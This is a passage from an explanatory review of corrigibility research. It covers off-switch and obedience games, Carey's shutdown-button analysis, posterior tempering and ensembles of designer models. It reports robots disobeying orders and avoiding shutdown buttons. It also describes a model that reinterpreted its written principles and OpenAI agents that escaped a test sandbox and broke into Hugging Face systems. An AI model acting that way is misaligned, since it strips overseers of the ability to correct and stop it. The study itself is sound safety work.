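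Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched that of the correct posterior. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a robot can have a reason to disable its off switch even when the person overseeing it never misjudges, if the two see different things. For example, suppose half of the robot's plans are worth +1 in any weather, and the other half are worth +5 on dry days and −5 on wet ones. Alice knows the weather but can't tell which kind of plan the robot is proposing. On a wet day a proposal is worth −2 on average, so she refuses it. The robot serves her better by carrying out the safe plans without asking and consulting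 her only on the risky ones.

### Obedience and the autonomy advantage

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, move from a single off switch to a series of orders. At each step, a person orders an action and the robot decides whether to carry it out. The paper defines two quantities:

obedience = probability that the robot carries out the order

autonomy advantage = average of (true reward of the robot's action − true reward of the ordered action)

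A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so a robot can do better than its orders only by sometimes disobeying them.

Milli and colleagues proved that a robot does better by inferring what a person wants than by blindly obeying whenever the person is fallible. Their ideal robot updates its beliefs about her reward after each order, then takes the action with the highest average reward under the posterior. The proof works because the robot can always carry out the order, so it departs from the order only when another action has a higher average. If the person never errs, every reward the robot still considers possible makes her order the best action, and the robot always obeys.

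The lava example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the robot that was mistaken about Alice's training maps now meets real lava. If lava is harmless, crossing is worth 1 more to Alice than going round, and if it is bad, going round is worth 3 more. Alice orders the robot to go round. The robot interprets her order with the same exponential rule it used for her proxy, and complies only if it then assigns more than 25% probability to hypothesis B, that lava is bad.

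| Times Alice has ordered it to go round | Probability of B (β = 1) | Probability of B (β = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1% | 0.013% |
| 1 | 19% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 45% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 74% | 55% |

At β = 1 the robot disregards the first order and obeys the second. At β = 3 it disregards the first two. With a higher β, the robot assumes that Alice is more skilled, so it gives each order more weight. But it also gave more weight to the proxy that misled it, so it starts with a more extreme mistaken belief. The calculation also treats each repeated order as an independent judgement. If the robot thought Alice was acting on the same mistaken belief about lava each time, repeating the order would barely change its mind.

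The robot calculates that crossing the lava would serve Alice better than obeying her. The theorem guarantees that the robot does at least as well as it would by following orders, *on average under its posterior*. This guarantee carries over to the real world only if the posterior is right.

### Ten features, ten actions and ten orders

Milli and colleagues tested what happens when it isn't right. At the start of each simulated episode, they drew the person's true weights for ten features at random. At each step the robot had ten actions to choose from, each with new random feature values, and the person ordered one of them. The steps were independent, so the robot didn't have to plan ahead. The paper's β measures how random the person is, so it runs the opposite way to the β in IRD. The experiments set it at 2, which is 0.5 on IRD's scale. (*The Off-Switch Game* uses the inverted scale too.)

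Most of the experiments used a simpler robot than the ideal one, with no prior. It acted on the maximum likelihood estimate, the reward that makes the orders so far most probable. When its model had the right features, this robot soon earned more reward than an obedient one. It obeyed less as it learned, until it carried out only the orders that were best for the person. Critics call a version of this the problem of fully updated deference, in which an agent stops deferring to people once it has learned all it can from them. When the person was less rational, the robot's eventual advantage over the obedient one was larger, but it took longer to reach because her orders were noisier evidence.

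The simpler robot has two advantages over the ideal one. A wrong β only rescales its inferred weights, so its actions stay the same, whereas the ideal robot's actions may change. The simpler robot is also at least as likely to obey the first order as any other robot that acts on an estimate of the person's reward.

Getting the features wrong mattered much more. A robot with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than one with the right features, and it still ended up with the largest possible advantage. A robot missing some features was less obedient than it should have been, and its advantage could be negative, meaning the person would have been better off with a robot that simply followed her instructions.

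A robot may override an order when the reason for it depends on something the robot can't represent, because the robot then treats the order as a mistake. If ten features matter equally and the robot's model includes only five, the robot will earn only about 71% of the best possible reward, even after it has learned the right weights for those five. A person whose own orders would earn more than that is better off with a robot that obeys.

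Extra features were harmless in this experiment partly because the researchers drew every feature independently, so the orders eventually showed which features didn't matter. In the earlier example, however, grass covered the mud on nearly all of Alice's maps, so her choices could never fully separate the two. The conclusion that too many features are far better than too few may not hold when features tend to occur together.

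Milli and colleagues also proposed a way for the robot to detect missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders unconditionally. For each order, it fits a reward to that order alone and checks whether it would have carried the order out under that reward. If its features are adequate, nearly every order should pass this check. If the share that passes is clearly below one, the robot concludes that its model is wrong and keeps obeying. Otherwise, it starts to act on its own reward estimate. In the simulations, this robot did better than the robot without the check when features were missing and just as well when none were.

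Suppose Alice can order a slow, medium or fast speed, and speed is the only feature in the robot's model of her reward. If she likes speed, fast is best, and if she dislikes it, slow is best. No weight on speed makes medium the best choice, so a robot acting on any such reward would refuse an order for medium, and the check would catch the problem. Now suppose the robot's model also includes noise, and medium is the quietest speed. The robot can then explain the order by a dislike of noise, so the check would miss the problem even if Alice's real reason was that her coffee would spill at high speed.

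The same thing happens on a larger scale in the paper's setup. With ten actions and random feature values, nine features are enough to make any action optimal under some set of weights, so the check can't detect that one of the ten features is missing. Omitting a feature does little harm when all ten matter about equally, but the missing feature could be the one that matters most, such as lava.

### A sign error and a shutdown button

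In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considered agents with an error in their own code. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) In one scenario, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a gamble worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability. The human knows the gamble's value and can tell the robot what to do.

In one case out of ten, however, a programmer has made a sign error. The faulty robot believes that the gamble is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the gamble whatever the human orders. In 5% of all cases the gamble loses 50, which lowers the average outcome by 2.5. Even if the human always gives the best order, the average outcome is −1.05.

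Now suppose the human can press a shutdown button after the robot has started the gamble but before it pays off. Shutting down is worth 0, but the faulty robot still expects 2 or 54 from carrying on, so the button doesn't help. The robot has the uncertainty that the off-switch game calls for, the right prior for the two cases, and a correct belief that the human rarely errs. But shutting down would be wrong in both of the cases it considers possible, so it treats the order as one of her rare mistakes.

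Carey instead proposes hard-coding the shutdown response, so that the robot always shuts down on command but uses Bayesian inference for everything else. The human can then order the safe action and shut the robot down if it starts the gamble anyway. The payoff is 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. If she also orders the gamble whenever she knows it is good, the average rises to 1.45, which recovers the whole 2.5.

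The hard-coded command creates a new problem if the robot can avoid situations in which anyone could give it. A faulty robot expects a shutdown to cost it a lot, so it has a reason to go around the button. Carey tried several remedies:

| Situation or remedy | What the faulty robot does | Can the human come out ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot can't avoid the button | Shuts down on command | Yes |
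| The robot can go around the button | Avoids the button | No |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a working robot | No, the average is zero |
| As above, but the reward for shutting down equals what the robot expected to earn by continuing, and avoiding the button costs a little | Shuts down on command | Yes |
| The same reward, but avoiding the button pays a little | Avoids the button | No |

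Utility indifference, the remedy in the last two rows, is meant to leave the robot with no preference about being shut down. Carey considers it too brittle because a tiny gain from dismantling the button, such as reusing its parts, is enough to defeat it.

A defender of the Bayesian approach could reply that the faulty robot's hypothesis space was too small. If the robot had given just 1% probability to having the sign wrong, it would have stopped after one shutdown order. Under its own model, a person issues such an order by mistake at most once in 200 times. The order would therefore have raised the probability that the gamble is the −50 kind to about 50%, and continuing would have been worth about −11 on average.

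This fixes one error that someone anticipated. Carey says that a wrong prior would cause the same trouble and a wrong discount rate would cause related problems. An agent that allowed for only some of these errors would still resist correction when it had the others. To allow for all of them, it would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is not computationally feasible.

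Carey also objects to the ten-order check. Suppose the robot's code treats two different actions as the same one, and the robot performs the worse of the two whenever it chooses this merged action. While the robot is still observing, it recognises every action the human chooses, so its predictions look perfect and it passes the check. Afterwards it performs the worse action indefinitely. If the better action was shutting down, the robot would permanently ignore shutdown orders.

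Carey therefore wants a shutdown mechanism whose code is small enough for programmers to verify rigorously and that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. The system should also have no incentive to remove it and a small incentive to keep it. Carey thought in 2017 that such a system was feasible, but the paper doesn't describe one.

### Following instructions or inferring intent

Literal obedience also fails, both in Lavaland and elsewhere. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should hand over control when its owner thinks it is going too fast in snow, but not when a child switches it to manual by accident. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, mentions an assistant that deletes all the files after a user asks it to clean up the desktop.

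An instruction also rarely settles what someone wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when there are two possible goals, and every action that is best under the true goal is also best under the other, an agent can't become certain of the true goal from a single action, even if the person never errs. For example, suppose Alice tells a robot to wait at the door. If she wants to come along, waiting is the only good action, but if she wants the robot to guard the house, waiting is one of two equally good actions. If the robot starts with even odds, the order raises them to only two to one in favour of her coming along. The robot can easily obey the order, but it still has to guess what to do next.

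The case for limits that inference may not override depends on whether the agent or the human is more likely to be wrong, and on whether the error can be detected. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, a robot that made its own decisions did better than an obedient one when its reward model had the right features, but could do worse when features were missing. The robot can't reliably tell which situation it is in, because it judges orders with the same model that may be faulty. Their paper concludes that designers should eventually aim for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but that for now it is crucial for robots to err on the side of obedience.

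Obedience also makes faults easier to notice. If a robot should always stop on command, a single refusal shows that something is broken. If it may refuse whenever it believes its owner's command doesn't reflect what she wants, a refusal might be good judgement or a malfunction. A commenter in an online discussion of *Claude's new constitution* similarly argued that once a language model has complicated goals of its own, developers can no longer treat its failure to cooperate as a clear warning sign.

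Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that a machine that always does what people ask may be unsafe, but that operators should be able to reject a machine's refusal because machines are sometimes wrong too.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a designer can restrict inference in some cases and still rely on it in all others. In Lavaland, inference made the robot more cautious than its instructions required. A robot that overrides an order to stay out of lava uses the same kind of inference to become less cautious. A designer could allow the first use and forbid the second, and would keep most of the benefit IRD showed in the 2017 experiments.

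Such a rule has drawbacks. Someone has to decide which orders count as limits, and some of those orders will be wrong. A car that always stops on command would also stop when the toddler tells it to, perhaps in fast traffic. The designer also has to say who may give the command, and the robot has to recognise that person. It can get this wrong too, but recognising her is a much smaller task than inferring everything she cares about.

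### Written instructions to language models

A language model's training can also conflict with an explicit instruction, though the model doesn't compute a posterior over rewards. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained Meta's small Llama 3 8B model to prefer one kind of answer, such as recommending a smaller reward now over a larger one later. They then gave it written principles requiring the opposite. In all five settings, the more the model had been trained, the more often it broke the principles. It also increasingly reinterpreted the principles or played them down in its reasoning. In one case it justified writing a racist essay by arguing that angry readers would go on to fight racism.

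This isn't Bayesian inference about what the user wants. The researchers rewarded the model until it nearly always gave the trained answer, and their main prompt asked for its view before it considered the principles. When they simply told it to follow the principles, the same trend usually appeared, though less smoothly. The result still suggests that a model's explanation of what an instruction "really" means may be weak evidence that the model is trying to follow the instruction.

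Developers' published specifications combine inference with fixed limits. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a model should obey developers and users except in listed categories that call for refusal or extra caution. *Our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that when instructions conflict, the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of the one with higher authority, and that nobody who uses the model can override certain hard rules. Anthropic relies more on judgement. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, with a few hard constraints such as a ban on helping to make bioweapons.

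A written limit works only if the model follows it. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, several OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to pass the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some agents noted in their reasoning that this was probably outside their task but continued, while others refused to take part. One agent stopped because of such doubts, then resumed when another agent posted a go-ahead, which it took for authorisation.

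Unlike the lava robot, which misreads what Alice wants, those agents recognised OpenAI's probable limit and continued anyway. OpenAI has since been building training environments meant to teach models to stay within their original task and permissions, to distrust unauthorised instructions, and to ask or stop when a task turns out to be impossible.

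## Discounting the evidence by tempering the update

A rule such as "always stop on command" limits what an agent may do with its conclusions. Tempering acts earlier, by making the evidence behind those conclusions count for less. The agent raises the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate, before multiplying it by the prior:

P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × P(proxy | w)^η

At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule. At η = 0 the agent ignores the proxy and keeps its prior. In between, η scales the evidence for one hypothesis over another:

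log posterior odds = log prior odds + η × log likelihood ratio

The designer model supplies the likelihood ratio, so an agent that doubts the model has reason to doubt the ratio. In the lava example, the agent wrongly believes that Alice's training maps contained lava. At β = 3, her proxy therefore favours hypothesis A (lava is harmless) over the truth, B (lava is bad), by about 7,700 to one. Tempering with η = 0.5 takes the square root of this ratio, reducing it to about 88 to one.

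| η | Probability of B | Chance that 100 samples include B | Probability of B if the agent lowers β to 3η instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00013 | 1.3% | 0.00013 |
| 0.5 | 0.011 | 68% | 0.013 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | almost 100% | 0.33 |

At η = 0.5, the worst-case planner needs about 265 samples for a 95% chance of including B, compared with 23,000 without tempering.

### Tempering compared with a lower β

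The last column of the table is close to the second but not equal to it. Whether tempering amounts to lowering β depends on how the agent computes the normalising constant.

Under the maximum-entropy approximation, which integrates over routes instead of summing over proxies, the whole likelihood is one expression raised to the power β:

likelihood = [ exp(w·φ̃) / ∫ exp(w·φ(route)) ]^β

Raising this to the power η changes the exponent from β to ηβ, so tempering is the same as replacing β with ηβ. Tempering by 0.5 at β = 3 means counting the proxy as one and a half demonstrations instead of three. An agent that uses the approximation doesn't need a separate η, and it couldn't estimate η and β separately from any data.

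With the exact constant, Z_β(w) is the sum of exp(β × w·φ̃) over every proxy Alice could have written, and the two methods differ:

tempered likelihood = exp(ηβ × w·φ̃) / Z_β(w)^η

likelihood with lower β = exp(ηβ × w·φ̃) / Z_ηβ(w)

The two likelihoods have the same numerator but different denominators. Tempering sums the terms and then raises the total to the power η, while lowering β raises each term to that power before summing. The two likelihoods are nearly equal for a hypothesis under which one proxy is far better than the rest. For a hypothesis under which all K proxies are equally good, the tempered likelihood is larger by a factor of K^(1−η). Compared with lowering β, tempering therefore favours hypotheses under which the designer hardly cared which proxy she wrote. In the lava example, the two proxies differ by one point under A and by three under B, so tempering leaves B slightly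 less probable than lowering β does.

Tempering and lowering β can have very different effects when the list of proxies is long. Suppose Alice chose from 10,000 proxies. Under one hypothesis she is indifferent between them, and under another her proxy scores 20/β points higher than every other, so she would almost certainly choose it. The evidence favours the second hypothesis by 10,000 to one. Tempering by 0.5 reduces this to 100 to one, but halving β reduces it only to about 6,900 to one, because even a much clumsier designer would pick the best proxy far more often than chance.

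An agent that lowers β still models a designer, but one who makes more mistakes. A tempered likelihood doesn't model any designer, because its probabilities for the possible proxies don't add up to one. Rescaling them to add up to one gives exactly the formula with the lower β. Lowering β therefore suits doubt about Alice's care, while tempering suits doubt about the model as a whole, including its record of her training maps.

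### Two justifications from statistics

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, start from a loss function that measures how badly each hypothesis fits the data. Out of all probability distributions over the hypotheses, they choose the one that minimises

w × (average loss) + (divergence from the prior)

where w is a weight and the divergence is the Kullback-Leibler kind. The solution is the prior multiplied by exp(−w × loss). They also require that two pieces of data lead to the same result whether the agent processes them together or one after the other, and prove that this forces the choice of divergence. If the loss is minus the logarithm of the likelihood, w = 1 gives Bayes' rule and any other w gives the tempered posterior with η = w.

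Miller and Dunson (2019), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, reach tempering by a different route. Ordinary Bayesian updating assumes that the model produced exactly the observed data. They assume only that the model produced data *close* to the observed data, as when recording errors have altered some results. The resulting "coarsened" posterior is approximately a tempered one, with

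η = α / (α + n)

where n is the number of observations and 1/α is the expected size of the discrepancy, measured as a divergence. The posterior is then about as narrow as nη observations would make it, and nη never exceeds α.

In their example, a coin is fair but errors make it appear to land heads 51% of the time. With enough tosses, the ordinary posterior rejects fairness. A coarsened posterior that tolerates errors of about two percentage points (α = 1,250) still makes fairness probable no matter how many tosses there are, but rejects it if heads come up 56% of the time.

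This is an advantage over a fixed η, which only delays a wrong conclusion. Suppose many designers, whose maps had no lava, write each of the two lava proxies half the time. At β = 3 and a fixed η of 0.1, the odds for A are 19 to one after ten proxies and more than a trillion to one after a hundred. The coarsened posterior can stay uncertain if α is set correctly. The designers' behaviour has a divergence of 3.8 from what B predicts. With α = 1/3.8, the probability of B is 13% after one proxy that ignores lava, and it approaches about 32% as the number of proxies grows without limit, half of each kind.

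But few people would guess an error that large in advance. Setting α = 10 already allows for a discrepancy 125 times larger than in the coin example. For a single proxy it gives η = 0.91, and B stays at 0.03%. The formula barely tempers the update when data are scarce, because it is meant for large datasets in which small errors accumulate.

Statisticians disagree about what the resulting numbers mean. Miller and Dunson (2015), in an early version of their paper, call the coarsened posterior valid Bayesian inference from limited information. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) argues that loss-based updating in general is a way of choosing decision rules, and amounts to updating beliefs only when the loss is logarithmic. The question matters little for a worst-case planner, which uses the posterior only as a source of candidate rewards, but more for a robot that decides whether to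 obey by comparing the probability of B with a threshold.

### What tempering leaves unrepaired

Tempering weakens the evidence without changing its direction. If the agent starts with even odds, A stays more probable than B at every η above zero. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) describes the general result for models with smoothly adjustable parameters. With plenty of data, a fixed η changes the width of the posterior but not its centre.

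Tempering changes only the likelihood, so a reward outside the hypothesis space keeps its prior probability of zero. After five proxies, the robot with a grass sensor but no mud sensor was 99% sure that Alice dislikes grass. Tempering with an exponent of 0.1 lowers this to 62%, but the robot still drives through the mud.

Tempering also discounts good evidence. In the first example, where the agent's model of Alice was correct, her choice of the detour proxy at β = 3 raises the probability that she minds grass from 50% to 74%. With tempering at η = 0.1, it rises only to 53%. Miller and Dunson (2015) say the main disadvantage of their method is that the posterior is too wide when the model is better than expected.

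A wider posterior makes a cautious planner take unnecessary detours. Suppose Alice's maps did contain lava and she doesn't mind it. The calculation is the same as before, so at η = 0.5 the planner samples B 68% of the time and avoids harmless ground. With the earlier stakes, crossing gains 1 if lava is harmless and loses 3 if it is bad, so the added caution is worthwhile only if the real chance that lava is bad, given such a proxy, is above one in four. If crossing bad lava lost 100, a chance of about one in a hundred would be enough.

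Tempering also does not necessarily make an agent easier to correct. At β = 3, the untempered robot obeyed Alice only the third time she ordered it to go round the lava. If it tempers both the proxy and her orders by 0.5, the probability of B after two orders is 19%, below the 25% at which it obeys, so she again has to give the order three times. If it tempers only the proxy, it obeys the second order. A designer who tempers the proxy to guard against a bad inference from it should therefore not temper later corrections.

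### Choosing η when there is only one proxy

The best-known method for choosing η from data is SafeBayes. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) tested it with models that made the common assumption that noise is the same everywhere. In their data, about half the points had no noise and lay exactly on the true line. Ordinary Bayesian inference favoured increasingly complicated curves as data accumulated, and predicted badly. In one example with 100 points, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted very well.

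SafeBayes tries a list of values, starting at 1 and going down. For each value it goes through the data in order:

1. It computes the tempered posterior from the points seen so far.
2. It works out how badly a hypothesis drawn at random from that posterior would predict the next point, on average.
3. It adds this error to a running total.

It then picks the η with the smallest total, or the largest such η if several tie. Scoring hypotheses one at a time matters because the ordinary Bayesian approach, which scores the predictions of the whole mixture, tends to choose an η close to 1 even when the model is wrong, as Grünwald and van Ommen found.

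With one proxy, SafeBayes always chooses η = 1. The only prediction it can score is the first, which the agent makes from the prior before η has any effect, so every value of η scores the same and SafeBayes picks the largest. More proxies may not help. If every designer leaves lava out, A predicts each new proxy very well, so the total error is smallest when the posterior settles on A fastest, which again happens at η = 1. SafeBayes selects a low η when the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate, but here the posterior concentrates on the wrong hypothesis.

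Other methods that rely on data have similar trouble. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, explain that an agent can't simply put a prior on η and learn it from the same data as everything else. They compute a posterior for η from separate, held-out data. One version of their method is designed to find the η that best predicts new data, and the other to find the η that gives the most probability to the best-fitting hypothesis. In the lava example the best-fitting hypothesis is A, so both would favour a high η.

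Predictive performance may not determine η, even with plenty of data. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) proves that in moderate to large samples the choice of η hardly affects predictions, which makes the search for the best-predicting value ill-defined. Ray and colleagues compared several methods for choosing η on simulated data from a model that left out a relevant variable, the same kind of error as a missing mud sensor. As the dataset grew, SafeBayes settled near a constant value, which lets the posterior keep becoming more certain. Bayesian cross-validation chose values that shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, so the evidence never counted for more than a fixed number of observations.

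An engineer could instead set η by judgement. Bissiri and colleagues point out that deciding how far one imagined observation should shift the odds between two hypotheses fixes the weight. The engineer might decide that a lava-ignoring proxy should never count for more than ten to one in favour of harmless lava. At β = 3 this gives η = 0.26 and leaves B at 9%. This method requires no data, but the engineer has to think of lava, or at least of features in general that a designer may have overlooked. Another of their rules sets the weight by comparing the information in the prior with the expected loss. It fails in the lava example because the even prior contains no information, which makes the weight zero. They advise against using it with a flat prior.

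Alexopoulos and Demiris (2025), in *On robust Bayesian causal inference*, choose the learning rate to estimate the quantity of interest accurately, here the effect of a policy, rather than to predict data accurately. Their score penalises error in the estimate, wide intervals, and intervals that miss the true value. In reward inference, the quantity of interest is the true reward, so a similar method would need designers whose true reward is known.

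Researchers can arrange this by giving people an objective to work towards, as Ghosal and colleagues did to fit β. Their simulations used four known objectives, with five responses to each. Under the maximum-entropy approximation, a fitted β would already include the right amount of tempering. But the value has to carry over from the practice objectives to the designer's own. It did so for short-sighted simulated people, but for overly optimistic ones the best β varied much more between objectives. Practice tasks also use maps the researchers chose, so they would measure Alice's slips but not the agent's mistakes about where she tested her real proxy.

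None of these papers tests tempering on reward functions that people designed. Ghosal and colleagues worked with demonstrations, comparisons and decisions to stop a robot, and the statisticians with ordinary datasets. The 2017 IRD experiments used the approximate formula and a sampled version of the exact one, and did not vary β. A natural first test would use the grid game in which 30 people wrote rewards for a hungry and thirsty agent. The researchers knew the objective those people were given, so they could compute the posterior from each reward at several values of η and measure the probability it assigns to that objective.

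## Using several designer models and falling back when none fits

An agent that doubts its designer model can consider several at once. The models might differ about how careful Alice is, which maps she tested on, or which proxies her software let her write. The agent gives each designer model m a starting probability and updates the models together with the rewards:

P(w, m | proxy) ∝ P(w) × P(m) × P(proxy | w, m)

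The probability of a reward w is then the sum of these products over all the designer models.

In the lava example, the agent wrongly believes that Alice's training maps contained lava. At β = 3, her lava-ignoring proxy leaves the truth, B (lava is bad), with a probability of 0.00013. Now suppose the agent allows a 10% chance that Alice never considered lava, in which case she was equally likely to write either proxy. The chance that she would write the one she did becomes:

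if lava is harmless (A): 0.9 × 0.953 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.907

if lava is bad (B): 0.9 × 0.00012 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.050

The probability of B is 0.050 / (0.907 + 0.050) = 0.052, about 400 times higher than before. A sample of 100 rewards now includes B 99.5% of the time instead of 1.3%, so a robot that plans for the worst sampled reward goes round the lava. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also describes a planner that avoids actions whose reward varies a lot between samples, which would benefit too. With the earlier stakes (crossing gains 1 if lava is harmless and loses 3 if it is bad), the variance of the reward for crossing rises from 0.002 to 0.79.

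Tempering weakens all the evidence by the same exponent, so a high enough β can still cancel its effect. The ensemble instead caps the evidence from one proxy. Alice's proxy can't favour A by more than 19 to one, however skilled the agent assumes she is, because there is always a 5% chance that she overlooked lava and happened to write that proxy.

The ensemble also makes the robot easier to correct. One order to go round raises the probability of B from 5.2% to 54%, well above the 25% at which the robot complies. With a single designer model at β = 3, Alice had to give the order three times.

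The result depends heavily on the 10%, which someone has to choose. If it were 1% instead, the probability of B would be 0.5%, and 100 samples would include B only 42% of the time. Even 10% may be too low for real designers, since more than half the participants in the hunger-and-thirst game submitted rewards that failed in some layouts.

### When all the models are wrong

An ensemble of designer models is still one Bayesian model with more hypotheses. If none of them is right, it can become confident in a wrong one, just as a single designer model can.

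Suppose the agent is unsure about Alice's skill and gives equal probability to β = 1, 2 and 3, but assumes under all three that her maps contained lava. The probability of B is 1.9% after one proxy that ignores lava and 0.006% after three. Although Alice left lava out by oversight, the three proxies also make the agent think she is more skilled. The probability of β = 3 rises from 33% to 45%, because a careful designer who didn't mind lava would write exactly these proxies.

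Allowing for an oversight is not enough if the agent is wrong about what an oversight looks like. A designer who never thinks about lava will probably leave it out of every proxy. The next table compares two ensembles that each include a 10% chance that Alice never considered lava in any of her proxies, but differ in what she would write in that case.

| Proxies so far, all ignoring lava | Probability of B if the agent expects a coin toss each time | Probability of B if the agent expects her to leave lava out every time |
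|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 2.9% | 9.8% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 13% |
| 100 | about 0 | 48% |

In the last column, one of the designer models is right, and the agent slowly returns to the even odds it should have had throughout. The coin-toss model is wrong in a detail that hardly matters for one proxy, but after ten proxies the model has lost almost all its influence.

### Planning for the worst model

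The agent could keep the designer models separate and choose the plan with the highest value under its least favourable model. Under the model in which Alice never considered lava, B has a probability of 50% and crossing is worth −1 on average, so the robot goes round. A robot that averaged over the whole ensemble would value crossing at 0.79 and cross. Planning for the worst model also removes the need to choose the 10% weight, because the robot would go round at 1% too.

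If the list of models is long, the agent loses much of the information in Alice's proxy. If it includes a model in which she overlooked grass, another in which she overlooked mud, and so on, it can never rely on her proxy to learn about those features. It would act as though she might not mind grass, or might even like it, even if she had penalised grass in every proxy.

The agent could drop models that the evidence has made improbable. In the coin-toss ensemble, however, the probability of the model in which Alice overlooked lava has fallen from 10% to 0.04% after ten proxies. An agent that dropped models below 1% would drop the only one that keeps it out of the lava.

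Worst-case guarantees also depend on the assumed model of the person. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) shows that such a model sets a minimum worst-case error that no method can reduce without more feedback. But if the model is wrong about how the person produced the feedback, the set of rewards used to calculate the worst case may not include the true one.

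### Combining sources that disagree

An agent can also compare different kinds of evidence, such as what Alice writes and what she does. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that if two sources leave different things ambiguous, combining them leaves less ambiguity than either does alone. Most kinds of evidence appear to leave similar ambiguities within one environment, so the paper suggests collecting data from several environments.

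That result assumes that the agent interprets each source correctly. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) examines what to do when it doesn't. In the paper's example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. Learning from her words gives high confidence that she prefers toast, while learning from her choices gives high confidence that she prefers cake. At least one of these conclusions is wrong, but the agent can't tell which.

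Bayes' rule would multiply the two likelihoods, even though every candidate reward fits at least one source badly. After rescaling, the posterior can concentrate on rewards that neither source supports. Suppose each source reports the value of cake with a standard error of 1, and one reports 0 while the other reports 10. The combined estimate is 5, with a standard error of 0.71, the same standard error as if both had reported 5.

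Krasheninnikov and colleagues wanted the agent to become less certain when its sources conflict. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), starts from two reward functions and produces each sample of the new distribution in three steps:

1. It draws a random mixing proportion, say 30%.
2. It simulates a set of behaviours, about 30% of them from an agent pursuing the first reward and the rest from an agent pursuing the second.
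3. It fits a single reward function to the whole set, using inverse reinforcement learning.

Repeating this gives a spread of rewards that lead to behaviour between that of the two originals. When the originals lead to the same behaviour, all the sampled rewards lead to it too. Krasheninnikov and colleagues proved that pursuing any sampled reward is at least as good for Alice as pursuing the worse of the two originals. The guarantee holds only in the environment where the agent combined the two rewards, so it wouldn't protect a robot that encounters lava for the first time.

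They tested MIRD and several alternatives in a small simulated kitchen. The agent can turn flour into dough and then make either cake or toast, or it can use the flour directly for pasta. It plans with a penalty for actions that would stop it from satisfying rewards it still considers possible. In one test, both reward functions gave 1 for pasta, but one gave 3 for cake and the other gave 3 for toast. Under MIRD, the agent made dough, which kept cake and toast possible but ruled out pasta.

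That is sensible if one of the two rewards is right. But if each is wrong about a different food, Alice may want neither cake nor toast, and pasta would be best. A variant called MIRD-IF allows for this by taking each feature's weight from either source, and the agent using it left the flour alone. No method can both allow for such errors and trust the sources wherever they agree, so the designer has to choose.

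In another test, one source gave a reward of 1 for toast and the other gave between 0.01 and 0.7 for cake. The best plan was to make dough and wait. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to let the stronger preference override the weaker one, but the fitted rewards occasionally penalised dough, which made the agent do nothing.

These methods depend on disagreement between sources to reveal a mistake. If Alice left lava out of her written reward and the agent never saw her encounter it, the sources won't conflict over lava. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that the more the agent trusts what its sources agree on, the less protection it has when they share an error.

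### Detecting evidence that nothing explains

An ensemble can include a model that represents no particular kind of designer, only the possibility that the evidence has nothing to do with the agent's hypotheses. If that model becomes probable, the agent can stop learning from the evidence and fall back on a default. The basic algorithm is:

1. For each candidate reward, score how good the person's input was compared with the best input she could have given.
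2. Find the highest score.
3. If it is above a threshold, update as usual.
4. If it is below, leave the beliefs unchanged and switch to the default behaviour.

The score has to be an absolute measure of fit, because a posterior only compares hypotheses with each other. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a simulated robot arm that helps a person steer. The robot's model included two possible goals, but the person was steering towards a third. The probability of one of the modelled goals quickly went to 1, and a robot that shared control according to this probability would have taken over completely. The fit of both modelled goals stayed low, so a robot that shared control according to fit left the person in full control.

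The robot estimates β from each input instead of assuming a fixed value, and this estimate is called situational confidence. A low estimate for every hypothesis suggests that the right one is missing.

Bobu and colleagues had developed this idea in 2018 for people who push a robot arm to correct it. When someone pushes, the robot works out how much the push changed each feature it knows about, and then finds the gentlest push that would have made the same change. In the later notation of *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), the estimate is:

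β̂ = k / ( 2λ × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) )

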